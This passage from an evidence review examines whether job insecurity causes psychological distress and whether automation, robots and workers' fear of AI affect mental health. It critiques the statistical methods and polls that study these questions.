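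## Does insecurity cause distress, and does the effect last?

If the payroll administrator reports in a survey that they worry about losing their job and feel low, the worry may have caused the low mood, or the low mood may have caused the worry (reverse causation). The administrator may also be a lifelong pessimist who would answer both questions gloomily in any job, or may have argued with their partner that morning. Each of these explanations would produce the same correlation. Caroli and Godard (2014), in *Does Job Insecurity Deteriorate Health?*, add that people in poor health may end up in less secure jobs.

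In *The contribution of job insecurity to socio-economic inequalities*, Marmot, Ferrie and colleagues examined the link between job insecurity and depression among British civil servants in the Whitehall II study. Differences in pessimism, vigilance, money problems, social support, job satisfaction and job control statistically accounted for over 80% of the link. Pessimism may well come before insecurity, but low job satisfaction could be one of the ways insecurity makes people depressed, so this result doesn't mean that 80% of the link is spurious.

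Researchers have several ways to narrow down the explanations.

| Method | How it works | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lagged model | Tests whether insecurity predicts later distress among people who are equally distressed now, and the reverse | Much of the distress that was already there | Temperament, other events |
| Within-person version | Does the same with each person's departures from their own average | Stable temperament | Events that affect both answers |
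| Instrument | Uses only the insecurity that comes from an outside cause, such as a law | Mood, temperament and reverse causation, if the outside cause affects health in no other way | Often a very imprecise estimate |
| Register outcome | Compares answers about insecurity with medical or death records | Mood on the day affecting both measures | Reverse causation; distress that never reaches a doctor |

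### Predicting later distress

In a study of first-time parents, *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum*, job insecurity during pregnancy predicted depressive symptoms 14 months after the birth, but it no longer did once the researchers adjusted for the parents' earlier symptoms. This adjustment can hide part of insecurity's effect, because insecurity may have caused some of those earlier symptoms.

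In *Review of 30 years of longitudinal studies*, De Witte, Pienaar and De Cuyper (2016) examined 57 studies that followed workers over time. They found strong evidence that job insecurity leads to exhaustion and to poorer mental wellbeing and self-rated health. The evidence for lower job satisfaction and engagement at work was weaker, with only half to two-thirds of the studies showing an effect. They concluded that insecurity affects health "rather than the other way round".

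The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second, because few of the studies tested for reverse causation, though those that did rarely found it. In an invited commentary, *Job Insecurity Research is Still Alive and Kicking Twenty Years Later*, Schaufeli accepted the review's conclusion but noted that over 45% of the studies came from Scandinavia, the Netherlands and Belgium. The effects could be larger in countries where losing a job has worse consequences.

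A later meta-analysis, summarised in *Mental illness rates among employees with fixed-term versus permanent employment contracts*, pooled 14 longitudinal studies with 43,568 participants. The odds of poor mental health were 1.52 times as high among workers who reported insecurity (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 1.70), and they were higher in every study. But the researchers could not establish a link between contract type and poor mental health. Contracts measure insecurity only indirectly, but part of the link with reported insecurity could also come from the kind of person who reports feeling threatened.

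Even a consistent link over time can arise without any effect. Sorjonen and Melin (2025), in *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, give the formula for a simple cross-lagged path:

Path = (r₂ − r₁ × s) / (1 − r₁²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between insecurity and distress in the first survey, r₂ is the correlation between insecurity in the first survey and distress in the second, and s is the correlation between the two distress scores. Suppose insecurity has no effect on distress, and the two are correlated only because pessimists score higher on both. Pessimism is stable, so r₁ and r₂ could both be 0.3, and s could be 0.6. The path from insecurity to later distress would then be (0.3 − 0.18) / 0.91, or 0.13. A common benchmark for these paths treats 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large, so the researchers would report a large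 effect that doesn't exist. This happens because a single distress score measures pessimism imperfectly, and the answer about insecurity adds some information about pessimism.

### Comparing people with themselves

The within-person version, a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, accounts for stable pessimism by comparing people with their own usual levels of insecurity and distress. It tests whether a rise above someone's usual insecurity is followed by a rise above their usual distress. It can't remove the effects of things that change, such as a divorce or a new manager.

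Sorjonen and Melin explain how such changes can produce misleading results in the model. Two workers might report the same rise in distress, though only one has also become more worried about their job. If a long divorce is raising that worker's answers about both distress and job worry, they are probably more distressed than their score suggests, because chance lowered it. Chance is unlikely to lower it as much next time, so their score will tend to rise compared with the other worker's. In the model, this rise looks like an effect of insecurity.

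One way to check whether worry really increases distress is to run the analysis backwards. If it does, then among workers who end up equally distressed, the more worried ones should have started out less distressed. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive prospective associations between food insecurity, self-esteem, and depressive symptoms*, applied this check to a study of 13,893 Korean adults. The original within-person analysis suggested that food insecurity and depression made each other worse. But in the backwards analysis, people with more food insecurity had started out more depressed than others who ended up equally depressed, which would suggest that food insecurity reduces depression. A model with no effects between the two also fitted the data well.

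Sorjonen and colleagues claim only that these data can't establish the effects, not that they have proved the effects absent. Their example is about food, but the problem could affect any study of job insecurity that uses the same model. A within-person result is more convincing if it also passes the backwards check.

### Young and older workers in Sweden

Lindberg, Rajaleid and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms*, tested whether job insecurity predicts later depressive symptoms and whether depressive symptoms predict later job insecurity. They used data on 14,827 employees from SLOSH, a Swedish survey, collected every two years between 2010 and 2020. Three questions measured worry about losing the job, and six measured depressive symptoms. The table gives the standardised path coefficients and 95% confidence intervals.

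| Group | Insecurity to later depressive symptoms | Depressive symptoms to later insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Women up to 35 (965) | 0.106 (0.044 to 0.168) | 0.063 (−0.009 to 0.134) |
| Men up to 35 (634) | 0.111 (0.026 to 0.197) | 0.065 (−0.029 to 0.159) |
| Women over 35 (8,264) | 0.044 (0.030 to 0.058) | 0.077 (0.061 to 0.093) |
| Men over 35 (6,024) | 0.047 (0.030 to 0.064) | 0.109 (0.090 to 0.128) |

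Among older workers, depressive symptoms predicted later insecurity more strongly than insecurity predicted later symptoms. Lindberg and colleagues suggest that depression may make older workers perform worse or take more sick leave, and that older workers may also expect more trouble finding another job. This finding contradicts the 2016 review's conclusion that the influence runs only from insecurity to symptoms, but it doesn't rule out an effect of insecurity.

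Among young workers, the reverse paths, from depression to insecurity, were not statistically significant, but these groups were small. The confidence intervals include the estimates for older workers, so the study can't rule out that depression affects young workers' insecurity.

The paths from insecurity to depressive symptoms were more than twice as large for young workers as for older ones. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the difference among women alone or among men alone, but probably not both differences together. Young workers often have fewer savings and less experience, so the same threat could well harm them more. The difference may also have a statistical cause, because depressive symptoms were more stable from one survey to the next in older workers, and in the formula above, a more stable outcome gives a smaller path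 even if the other correlations stay the same.

Lindberg and colleagues' model reduces the influence of stable differences between people, but separates them less explicitly than the random-intercept version does. Pessimism could therefore explain part of the paths in both directions.

### Changes in the law

Caroli and Godard used dismissal laws as an instrument for job insecurity in a 2010 survey of men in 22 European countries. They reasoned that a strict law should make workers feel safer mainly in industries where employers would otherwise dismiss many people. They estimated each industry's natural dismissal rate from figures for the United States, where such laws are almost non-existent. A worker's mood affects neither the law nor the American dismissal rate, so neither can reflect reverse causation.

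In an ordinary analysis, insecurity was linked to almost every health problem in the survey, including depression or anxiety, fatigue and insomnia. When the analysis used an instrument based on dismissal laws, only headaches or eyestrain and skin problems still had a statistically significant link. This is a reason to be cautious about the ordinary correlations, but only weak evidence that insecurity doesn't cause depression. Laws explain only part of why people feel insecure, so an estimate that uses only that part can easily miss a real effect. *The causal effect of job insecurity on health* used dismissal laws similarly for people aged 40 to 70 in 20 European countries, and its results contradict Caroli and Godard's.

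*The asymmetric experience of gains and losses in job security on health* (Lepinteur, 2021) studied a 1999 increase in a French tax on laying off older workers, which made some workers' jobs safer and others' less safe for reasons unrelated to their health. Workers who lost security reported worse health as a result, while those who gained it reported no improvement. The study measured general health, not distress.

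Miele's British estimate covers everyone approaching redundancy, whatever they expected, so it also avoids most of the problem of reverse causation, and it does measure distress. Together, these two studies are better evidence that the threat of losing a job causes harm than the many studies that correlate answers to one questionnaire with answers to another.

### Prescriptions, sick leave and suicide

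In *Associations between cognitive and affective job insecurity and incident purchase*, Blomqvist, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied Swedish employees' purchases of psychotropic drugs, a group that includes antidepressants and sedatives. Later papers cite the research as evidence of a link between job insecurity and these purchases. Pharmacy records don't depend on how someone felt when they filled in a survey, so one day's mood can't distort both the reported insecurity and the record of drug purchases. However, an illness that has already begun could still explain both, since someone who is becoming depressed may report feeling insecure in March and collect a first prescription in June.

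Blomqvist, Alexanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Downsizing and purchases of psychotropic drugs*, also used register data to identify workers whose jobs were under threat. They followed 2.3 million Swedes who had been in stable employment, about 915,000 of whom worked at places that cut staff by at least 18% from one year to the next. According to *The worries of working*, a dissertation based on this line of research, employees who left a downsizing workplace had begun to buy more psychotropic drugs before the cuts. This fits an anticipation effect, and it can't be explained by how people answer questionnaires. But some of these people may have left because they were already unwell, and fear of losing their jobs may not have been the only source of strain.

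The evidence on sick leave is less clear. Blomqvist, Högnäs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between perceived job insecurity and sickness absence*, studied 20,882 Swedish employees. Workers who felt insecure in their jobs had 1.38 times the odds of taking at least two weeks' sick leave for a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety, over the next two years (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.68). When the study compared the same people at different times, the odds ratio was 0.83 (0.59 to 1.17). That estimate is based on only 1,002 people, but its interval excludes 1.38, so stable differences between people may explain much of the original link. Insecure workers may also avoid sick leave for fear of looking dispensable, so these records may understate their distress.

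*Perceived job insecurity and risk of suicide and suicide attempts* (Blomqvist, Virtanen and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of the few longitudinal studies of job insecurity and suicide. It followed 65,571 Swedish employees who said, between 1991 and 2003, whether they were under threat of dismissal. Over an average of 19 years, 33 of the 8,629 who said yes died by suicide (0.38%), compared with 137 of the other 56,942 (0.24%). After adjustment for differences such as age, education and family situation, the risk was 1.49 times as high in the threatened group (confidence interval 1.01 to 2.20).

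Reverse causation doesn't seem to explain much of this, since the figure fell only to 1.46 after adjustment for earlier poor mental health, although its interval (0.99 to 2.16) then just included 1, or no effect. The link was also stronger in the first ten years (1.93), as one would expect if the threat mattered. But the threatened employees were no more likely to attempt suicide (1.03). The researchers suggest that people who die by suicide and people who survive an attempt are partly different groups. With only 33 deaths among threatened employees, chance is another possible explanation. If the whole association were causal, it would mean about 11 extra deaths among 8,629 people over two decades.

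*Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* pooled this study with two much smaller ones, from Hungary and China. Its summary gives a risk ratio of 1.64 for job insecurity, but its main results section gives 2.10, with no explanation of the difference. The higher figure depends partly on the Hungarian study, which had 120 participants and an odds ratio of 5.90. The Chinese study counted events such as being fired or arguing with a boss as job insecurity. The Swedish estimate of about 1.5 is more reliable.

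### Do people get used to it?

A worker who fears AI may be insecure for years, much longer than the British workers awaiting redundancy.

The Whitehall II researchers compared civil servants' answers in two surveys two and a half years apart, and Ferrie and colleagues published the full results in 2002. According to Marmot and colleagues, people who felt insecure about their jobs in both surveys reported the most ill health. Those who became insecure between the surveys also reported more than those who felt secure throughout. Those who regained their security had not fully recovered, especially psychologically. The researchers adjusted for people's health at the start of the study, when their jobs were secure, but they were still comparing different people, and someone prone to worry is more likely to feel insecure in both surveys.

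The 2025 Swedish sick-leave study found a similar pattern. An estimated 3.0% of people who had felt secure in two surveys in a row took sick leave for a common mental disorder in the next two years, compared with 4.5% of those who had become insecure, 4.3% of those who had stopped feeling insecure, and 5.0% of those who had felt insecure both times. But the margins of error are wide, and neither becoming insecure nor regaining security had a statistically significant effect.

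*Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* (Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses German survey data on 12,624 people, each followed for at least nine years between 2002 and 2020, and compares each person's mental health at different times. Mental health scores ranged from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 15. People counted as insecure in any year when they were at least somewhat concerned about their job security.

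Mental health scores were 1.9 points lower in an insecure year, not counting any lasting effect. That is about 0.13 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 implied by Kim and von dem Knesebeck's meta-analysis. Each insecure year also did some lasting harm. The table shows the two effects combined, relative to people who were never insecure or out of work.

| Years of insecurity so far | Change in score while insecure | Change in score after it ends |
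|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −3.2 | −1.3 |
| 14 | −4.1 | −2.2 |

People seem to adapt to insecurity only in that later years add less harm. Each of the first four years left about 0.3 points of lasting harm, and each of the next ten left about 0.1 points. Severe worry did more harm than mild worry, and less educated people suffered more than highly educated people. Unemployment lowered scores by 4.6 points while it lasted, more than twice as much as insecurity did, and also left lasting harm.

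### Recovery when the threat ends

Most of the improvement in mental health in the German data came as soon as people stopped feeling insecure. Mikucka and colleagues found no further recovery over the next three years. But they measured worry and mental health in the same survey, so a passing low mood could also explain the quick recovery. Someone who feels gloomy one year and cheerful the next will report both less worry and better mental health, whatever has happened to their job.

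The lasting harm is harder to explain by a low mood that has since passed. It could still come from something else that worsens over the years, such as working conditions in a declining industry, and people in failing health may be less able to leave insecure jobs. The French tax study also suggests that recovery is slow or incomplete, because workers whose jobs became safer did not report better health.

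Schaufeli describes a study that he and Sidney Dekker carried out in the 1990s in four threatened departments of an Australian public transport company. Two closed during the study, and their staff either moved to other public-sector jobs or left with redundancy payments, without losing income. The other two stayed open but remained under threat. Neither the staff nor the researchers had known which departments would close. Two months after the first survey, the people whose jobs had gone were in better psychological health than those whose jobs were still under threat. Support from colleagues, managers and unions did not seem to protect this second group. The financial protection probably helped the first group a great deal, so the result can't show that an ordinary layoff would be a relief.

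If the German estimates apply to AI, a payroll administrator who worried for five years would score about 3.5 points lower in the fifth year than if they had never worried, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. If they then became confident their job was safe, they would still score about 1.5 points lower. But few of the workers in the German data can have feared that their whole occupation would be automated, and that threat may never clearly end.

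## Mental health in jobs that machines can do

A worker's mood can affect how insecure they say they feel, but not how much of their work software can do. Some researchers therefore compare people in more and less automatable jobs, or in industries and places with more and fewer robots, instead of relying on workers' stated fears. This removes much of the problem of reverse causation. But technology can also change people's pay, safety and daily tasks, so differences in mental health may not come from expectations alone.

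### How researchers score exposure

Researchers score an occupation's exposure by listing its tasks and judging which ones a technology could perform. Suppose payroll administrators spend 40% of their time entering and checking hours, 30% calculating pay, and 30% answering questions and settling disputes. If software can do the first two, the occupation's exposure is 70%.

An occupation's automation risk score does not reflect differences between people with the same job title. *Displaced or depressed?* (Blasco, Rochut and Rouland, 2024) cites research in which the estimated automation risk of American jobs fell from 38% to 9% when the estimate accounted for the different tasks people do within an occupation.

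Other measures are closer to actual use of the technology, but most still involve some guesswork.

| Measure | How researchers score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do | Ignores whether anyone uses it |
| Description of the job | Workers say how repetitive and closely controlled their work is | Also measures dull work |
| Robots in an industry | Number of robots per worker | Many workers in the industry never see one |
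| Robots in a city | National robot numbers, weighted by the city's mix of industries | Nobody counts the city's robots |
| Purchases by a firm | Records of robot imports | Misses the period when workers only expect a robot |

For the city measure, suppose carmakers across the country have 100 robots per 10,000 workers and textile firms have 5. A city with half its jobs in each industry scores 52.5, and a city with only textile jobs scores 5. The first city gets the higher score even if its own car plants have no robots.

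German data show how far exposure can run ahead of adoption. Giuntella, König and Stella (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being*, classed an occupation as highly exposed if an above-average share of its workers used AI-type systems at least weekly in 2020. About 62% of the workers in their sample had started out in such an occupation. Yet only 2% of German firms used AI before 2016, 6% in 2019 and 10% in 2021. (The share of workers at those firms may be higher, since large firms employ more people.)

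### Automatable jobs are also worse in other ways

Blasco and colleagues used a 2016 survey of 13,544 French employees. They called a job automatable if the worker did repetitive tasks at a pace set by someone or something else, and followed detailed instructions with no say in how to do the work. About 19% of employees had such a job. The share was 59% among checkout assistants and less than 1% among teachers and psychologists.

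The survey included a short psychiatric interview that checks for a major depressive episode or generalised anxiety disorder. This comes closer to a diagnosis than a distress score does. About 16% of people in automatable jobs met the criteria for at least one of the two, compared with 8% of other employees. But people in automatable jobs also had less education, poorer earlier health, more physical risks and less predictable hours. Blasco and colleagues therefore matched them with similar people in other jobs. The table shows how the gap shrank as they matched on more characteristics.

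| Matched on | Gap in depression or anxiety disorder |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 points |
| Personal characteristics, occupation, pay and contract | 6.9 points |
| The same, plus health history | 6.9 points |
| The same, plus working conditions instead of health history | 5.4 points |
| All of these | 3.2 points |

More than half of the original gap disappears. The remaining 3.2 points mean that about 16% of these workers had a disorder, when about 13% would have had one in a job that was harder to automate. If the effect is real, it amounts to about 6 extra cases per 1,000 employees in the whole workforce.

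It is much less clear that fear of automation causes those cases. Blasco and colleagues matched workers on many working conditions but could not match on monotony, pace and lack of control, because they used those to define an automatable job. A checkout assistant who has never thought about automation may be depressed by scanning groceries all day at someone else's pace.

Depressed workers may also describe the same job as more monotonous. To check this, Blasco and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores based on occupation, which don't depend on a worker's mood, and again found worse mental health among workers in automatable jobs. However, routine work also gets high scores on this measure, so monotony could still explain the result.

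There is some evidence that fear plays a part. People in automatable jobs were more likely to feel insecure, to expect to need different skills within three years, and to fear being moved to another job against their wishes. They also reported more intense work, which could harm their mental health even if they did not fear the future.

### What happens when robots arrive

Studies of robots have an advantage because researchers can follow the same workers as the number of robots changes. Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner (2024), in *Are they coming for us?*, combined data from a long-running German survey with the number of robots in 14 manufacturing sectors between 2002 and 2018. Workers' mental health tended to worsen as their sector acquired more robots. Worries about job security and a weaker sense of achievement at work accounted for most of the link.

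In an earlier version of the research, Abeliansky and Beulmann (2019) found that a 10% rise in robots per worker was associated with a fall in mental health of 0.0059 standard deviations. They calculated that in rubber and plastics, where robots per worker rose by about 2,000%, mental health would have fallen by 1.18 standard deviations. That is hard to believe, since it is several times the usual estimates for the effect of unemployment. They multiplied the effect of a 10% rise by 200. But if each successive 10% rise does the same harm, a 2,000% increase is only 32 such rises, and the total fall is about 0.19 standard deviations.

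The two versions also differ on who suffers most. In the 2019 version, younger workers and those in middle-level occupations were worst affected, while in the 2024 version, workers close to retirement and those in low-skilled occupations were. The later version covers more years and fewer sectors, so the results for particular groups seem to depend on which years and sectors are included.

WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024) quotes Prettner as saying that the harm does not come from a general dislike of technology. The economists suspect that workers feel they achieve less because robots weaken the connection between their own work and the finished product. This change in the job itself could make people unhappy even if they were certain they would keep the job.

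In Norway, robots seem to have affected workers' physical health more clearly than their mental health. *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) uses customs records to find the year each manufacturing firm first imported a robot, and links those records to doctors' records of sick leave between 2003 and 2018. It compares workers at these firms with workers at firms that bought their first robot at least five years later. The main analysis covers people who stayed at the same firm from three years before the purchase to four years after. A second analysis uses each firm's average sick leave, regardless of who works there. An asterisk marks a change that is unlikely to be due to chance.

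| Reason for sick leave | Average days a year before robots | Change for workers who stayed | Change in the firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 11.1 | +1.7* | +2.5* |
| Muscle, bone and joint problems | 5.6 | +0.8* | +1.1* |
| Psychological problems | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6* |
| Injuries | 1.2 | +0.2* | +0.2 |

Workers with routine tasks took about five more days of sick leave a year, while office workers showed no significant change.

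The result for psychological sick leave offers limited reassurance. Among workers who stayed, the estimated rise was about 15%, the same proportion as for sick leave in general, but the margin of error runs from a small fall to a rise of about a third. The firms' averages rose more, partly because people with earlier psychological diagnoses were less likely to leave after the firms adopted robots. The main analysis follows only the people who stayed, so it leaves out anyone who lost their job or was worried enough to find another one.

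Total sick leave did not start to rise before the robots arrived, although it might have if workers had dreaded them. But workers may not have known that a robot was coming, and frightened workers may avoid taking sick leave. Norwegian workers also have strong protection against dismissal and can get full sick pay for up to a year, so they may have had less to fear than workers elsewhere.

### Studies that find benefits or no change

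In China, workers in cities with more robots reported slightly better mental health. In *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied 7,731 employed people surveyed in 2014. They use "industrial AI" to mean industrial robots, which they measured with the city method described above. The survey asked how often people felt depressed, nervous, restless or hopeless, found everything difficult, or thought life was meaningless. Workers in cities with one standard deviation more robots gave healthier answers to all six questions, by 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations.

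Yang and colleagues argue that robots improved mental health by raising wages and shortening working hours, since cities with more robots had higher wages and shorter hours. They also point out that China was short of industrial workers, so a robot was more likely to fill a vacancy than to take someone's job. This is plausible and would explain why Chinese workers might react differently from Germans. But the main comparison already adjusts for household income, so higher pay can explain only the part of the improvement that this adjustment misses.

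The study's main weakness is that it compares cities in a single year. Cities with many carmakers get high robot scores, and they may differ from textile cities in many other ways that affect mental health. Yang and colleagues tried to address this by using American robot numbers as an instrument. However, they combined those numbers with the same data on each Chinese city's mix of industries, so cities with many carmakers score high on the instrument too.

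Wei and Li (2022), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers*, found a larger benefit in a sample of 550 Chinese workers. Those who said their employer used AI, robots or highly automated processes scored 1.6 points lower on a 20-question depression scale, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Satisfaction with the work environment accounted for about 11% of the difference, and overtime for none. This study also surveyed people only once, and firms that can afford robots may be better employers in other ways.

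Giuntella and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on mental health in Germany. They followed about 16,000 people between 2000 and 2020, and compared workers from occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after 2015, when German firms began to adopt it more quickly. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards the more exposed workers became more worried about their job security and finances, and less satisfied with their jobs and lives. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.04 standard deviations, about 13% of the effect of being unemployed. But their SF-12 mental component scores, anxiety and rates of diagnosed depression did not change significantly. The paper is preliminary, and it covers only people who had started work before 2000, so it can't show how AI affected younger workers.

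The study could easily have missed distress caused by worry about AI, so this result doesn't establish that people can worry about AI without becoming distressed. Suppose that exposure to AI made an extra 10% of these workers feel insecure about their jobs, and that each one's mental health fell by 0.13 standard deviations, as Mikucka and colleagues estimated for a year of job insecurity in Germany. The average for all exposed workers would fall by only 0.013 standard deviations, a third of the change in life satisfaction that Giuntella and colleagues were able to detect.

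### How benefits can hide the effect of fear

An average effect of zero can also mean that a technology helps some workers and harms others. The figures in this table are invented, except for the harm to frightened workers, which matches the estimate for job insecurity in Kim and von dem Knesebeck's meta-analysis.

| Group | Workers | Change in each worker's mental health | Effect on the overall average |
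|---|---|---|---|
| Fear losing their jobs | 200 | −0.14 SD | −0.028 SD |
| Get safer or lighter work | 400 | +0.07 SD | +0.028 SD |
| Notice no difference | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 0 |

If 200 people feel worse and others feel better by the same total amount, the average will show no effect. One person can also experience both effects. A payroll administrator may be glad that software has taken over the dullest part of the month, and still lie awake worrying about which tasks it will take over next.

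There is good evidence that robots make some work safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, found that American areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had about 1.2 fewer workplace injuries a year per 100 workers. These areas also had more deaths from drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems. Insurance Journal's *Robots May Reduce Physical Injuries But Raise Substance Abuse, Mental Health Issues* (2022) presented this as harm to people who work alongside robots. But the death counts cover whole areas, including people who had already lost their jobs, so they are weak evidence about fear among people who still have jobs.

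In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found that when workers' exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, their jobs became 4% less physically demanding and disability fell by 5%. They found no significant effect on mental health. German workers may not have been very afraid, since they have strong unions and legal protection against dismissal. Or the relief of lighter work may have cancelled out the fear. Abeliansky and colleagues found that robots made German workers more worried about their jobs, which supports the second explanation, but the two studies have conflicting results on whether mental health got worse overall.

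Whenever a study finds no effect, it is easy to say that a benefit and a harm cancelled out, so that explanation needs separate evidence of both. The benefit isn't guaranteed, since routine workers in the Norwegian study took more sick leave for muscle and joint problems after robots arrived.

Workers can start to fear a machine as soon as they hear about it, but it can't make their work lighter until their employer installs it. An administrator whose employer is still deciding whether to buy payroll software, for example, can already be worried about it while having just as much work as before. Studies that measure mental health after adoption may therefore underestimate the harm to workers before the machine arrives.

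### Separating fear from changed tasks

Abeliansky and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of worry with a mediation analysis. They estimated how much robots increase worry and how much mental health falls with each extra point of worry, then multiplied the two. Suppose more robots raise worry by 0.2 points, and mental health is 2 points lower for each point of worry. Worry then appears to lower mental health by 0.4 points. But if half of the link between worry and mental health exists because low mood makes people worry, the true figure is 0.2.

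The economists also used an instrumental variable for the number of robots, which helps to show that robots affect mental health. But this doesn't remove the effect of low mood on worry, so the evidence that robots harmed German workers' mental health is better than the evidence that fear of losing their jobs caused the harm.

Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026) instead use exposure as an instrument for reported worry about AI in a Japanese study, *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention*. But exposure can also affect mental health through the changes in pay, safety and tasks described above, so this method may not isolate the effect of worry.

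Some research suggests that automation affects workers' wellbeing through something other than fear. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a 2026 study of over 8,000 employees in the European Union, found slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among people with more exposure to AI and automated management at work. It tested whether this was because the technology made them feel threatened, but the data did not support this. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* describes research on how robots affect workers' autonomy, sense of competence and relationships with colleagues, all of which can change even when a job is safe.

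None of these studies cleanly separates the effects of fearing job loss from the effects of changes in the work. To do that, researchers would need to measure workers' mental health after their employer announces a new system but before anyone's tasks change, and compare it with that of similar workers who have heard no such news. Ideally, some employers would then cancel their plans, as happened when the British journalists' redundancy notices were withdrawn.

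The studies are also a poor match for the workers who now worry most about AI. Robots threaten welders more than payroll administrators, and the French, Norwegian, Chinese and German data on mental health all predate ChatGPT. In 2016 a French payroll administrator might have had a highly automatable job without knowing it, and so without being distressed by it.

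## What surveys of workers' fear of AI show

Polls about the fear of losing jobs to AI have produced very different results. In early 2026, 19% of American workers thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, according to Gallup surveys reported in Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. But 71% of Americans told Reuters they were worried that AI could put vast numbers of people permanently out of work, according to Landymore's *It Turns Out That Constantly Telling Workers They’re About to Be Replaced*.

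### Why the figures range so widely

The table compares these polls with several others. The CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, reports the figures from the American Psychological Association (APA) and the Pew Research Center. *Workers around the world are scared* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of more than 39,000 workers by the payroll company ADP, and ADP Research gives a separate figure for daily AI users. The Japanese figure comes from the study by Yamada and colleagues.

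| Who answered | What they said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers, 2023–26 (Gallup) | Technology is very likely to eliminate my job within five years | 3–4% | Makridis |
| Japanese workers who have used AI, 2025–26 | I am at least somewhat anxious that AI might replace my job | 17% | Yamada and colleagues |
| US workers, early 2026 (Gallup) | Technology is somewhat or very likely to eliminate my job within five years | 19% | Makridis |
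| Daily AI users (ADP) | I strongly agree that I am scared AI will replace my job | 31% | ADP Research |
| US workers, 2024 (APA) | I worry that AI will make some or all of my duties obsolete | About 40% | CFA Institute |
| Americans (Pew) | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | CFA Institute |
| Americans (Reuters) | I worry that AI could put vast numbers of people permanently out of work | 71% | Landymore |
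| Workers in 36 countries, 2025 (ADP) | I do not strongly agree that my job is safe from elimination | 78% | Lichtenberg |

Some pollsters ask people about their own jobs and others ask about jobs in general, and the answers can differ greatly without contradicting each other. If all workers expected AI to eliminate one job in five, all of them would tell Pew that there will be fewer jobs, but perhaps only a fifth would tell Gallup that they expect to lose their own. Polls about jobs in general, like the one by Reuters, are therefore a poor guide to how many people worry about losing their own jobs to AI.

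The share of depression that insecurity about AI might account for also depends on which workers are counted as insecure. Most of Gallup's 19% answered "somewhat likely", and only 3% or 4% of workers answered "very likely". The earlier estimate of 5.2% counted all 19% as insecure. If only those who answered "very likely" are counted, the same formula gives about 1%.

The APA asked about duties, so its figure includes workers such as a payroll administrator who expects software to take over the timesheets but not the whole job. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of research on AI and psychology, seems to omit this distinction. It cites a 2024 report, probably the same survey, as finding that 41% of American workers worry about "job obsolescence".

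The ADP survey of 36 countries is the hardest to interpret. As Lichtenberg reports it, the question did not mention AI, and the 78% includes workers who agreed, but not strongly, that their job was safe. In Japan only 5% of workers strongly agreed, the lowest share of any country. But in Yamada and colleagues' Japanese data, which covered only workers who had used AI, 62% disagreed or strongly disagreed that they were anxious about AI replacing them. Although the samples differ, it seems likely that most of the Japanese workers who did not strongly agree that their job was safe had something other than AI in mind or were just being cautious.

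Surveys also cover different time periods. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 6,224 people in four countries, asked about the next ten years, and presumably more workers expect to be replaced within ten years than within five. In a Fox News poll cited in SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, 69% of employed voters were not concerned that their job would be cut within five years. At most 31% were concerned, compared with Gallup's 19%, perhaps because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

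Gallup's 19% is probably the best available estimate for the United States, because the question is about the worker's own job, the sample is nationally representative, and Gallup has asked the question repeatedly since 2023. The question covers robots and other new technology as well as AI, so the share who fear AI specifically may be a little lower.

### Is the fear growing?

Workers' fear of AI seems to be growing slowly in the United States. The share who thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The 18% and Makridis's 19% both come from Gallup surveys in early 2026. The February 2026 survey sampled 23,717 employees (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), so sampling error is unlikely to explain the three-point rise. Among employees of organisations that had adopted AI, the share was 23% (SAN).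 The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 31% to 39% in a year (Gallup, 2026).

Finnish employees feared being replaced by technology about as much in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, as in 2018, according to national surveys compared in *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026). The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to an online form between those years, and people may admit to more fear online, so fear could actually have fallen. But in 2023, 71% of Finnish employees said their workplace did not use AI at all, so many had little reason to worry yet.

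The Finnish data also provide a partial test of whether such fears come true. Using national registers, Bryson and colleagues tracked respondents after the survey. Workers who feared replacement were no more likely to change occupation, return to education or leave work. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong safety net and high levels of trust may soften the effects of new technology. These fears mostly predate generative AI, so the findings are only weak evidence that today's fears are mistaken.

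### Who paid for the poll

Companies that sell therapy or counselling to employers have a commercial reason to publish alarming figures about anxiety at work, so their surveys deserve less weight. A company can ask a question that almost anyone would agree with, recruit people who already use its services, and publish only striking results. If the press release leaves out the question's wording and how respondents were recruited, readers can't correct for any of this.

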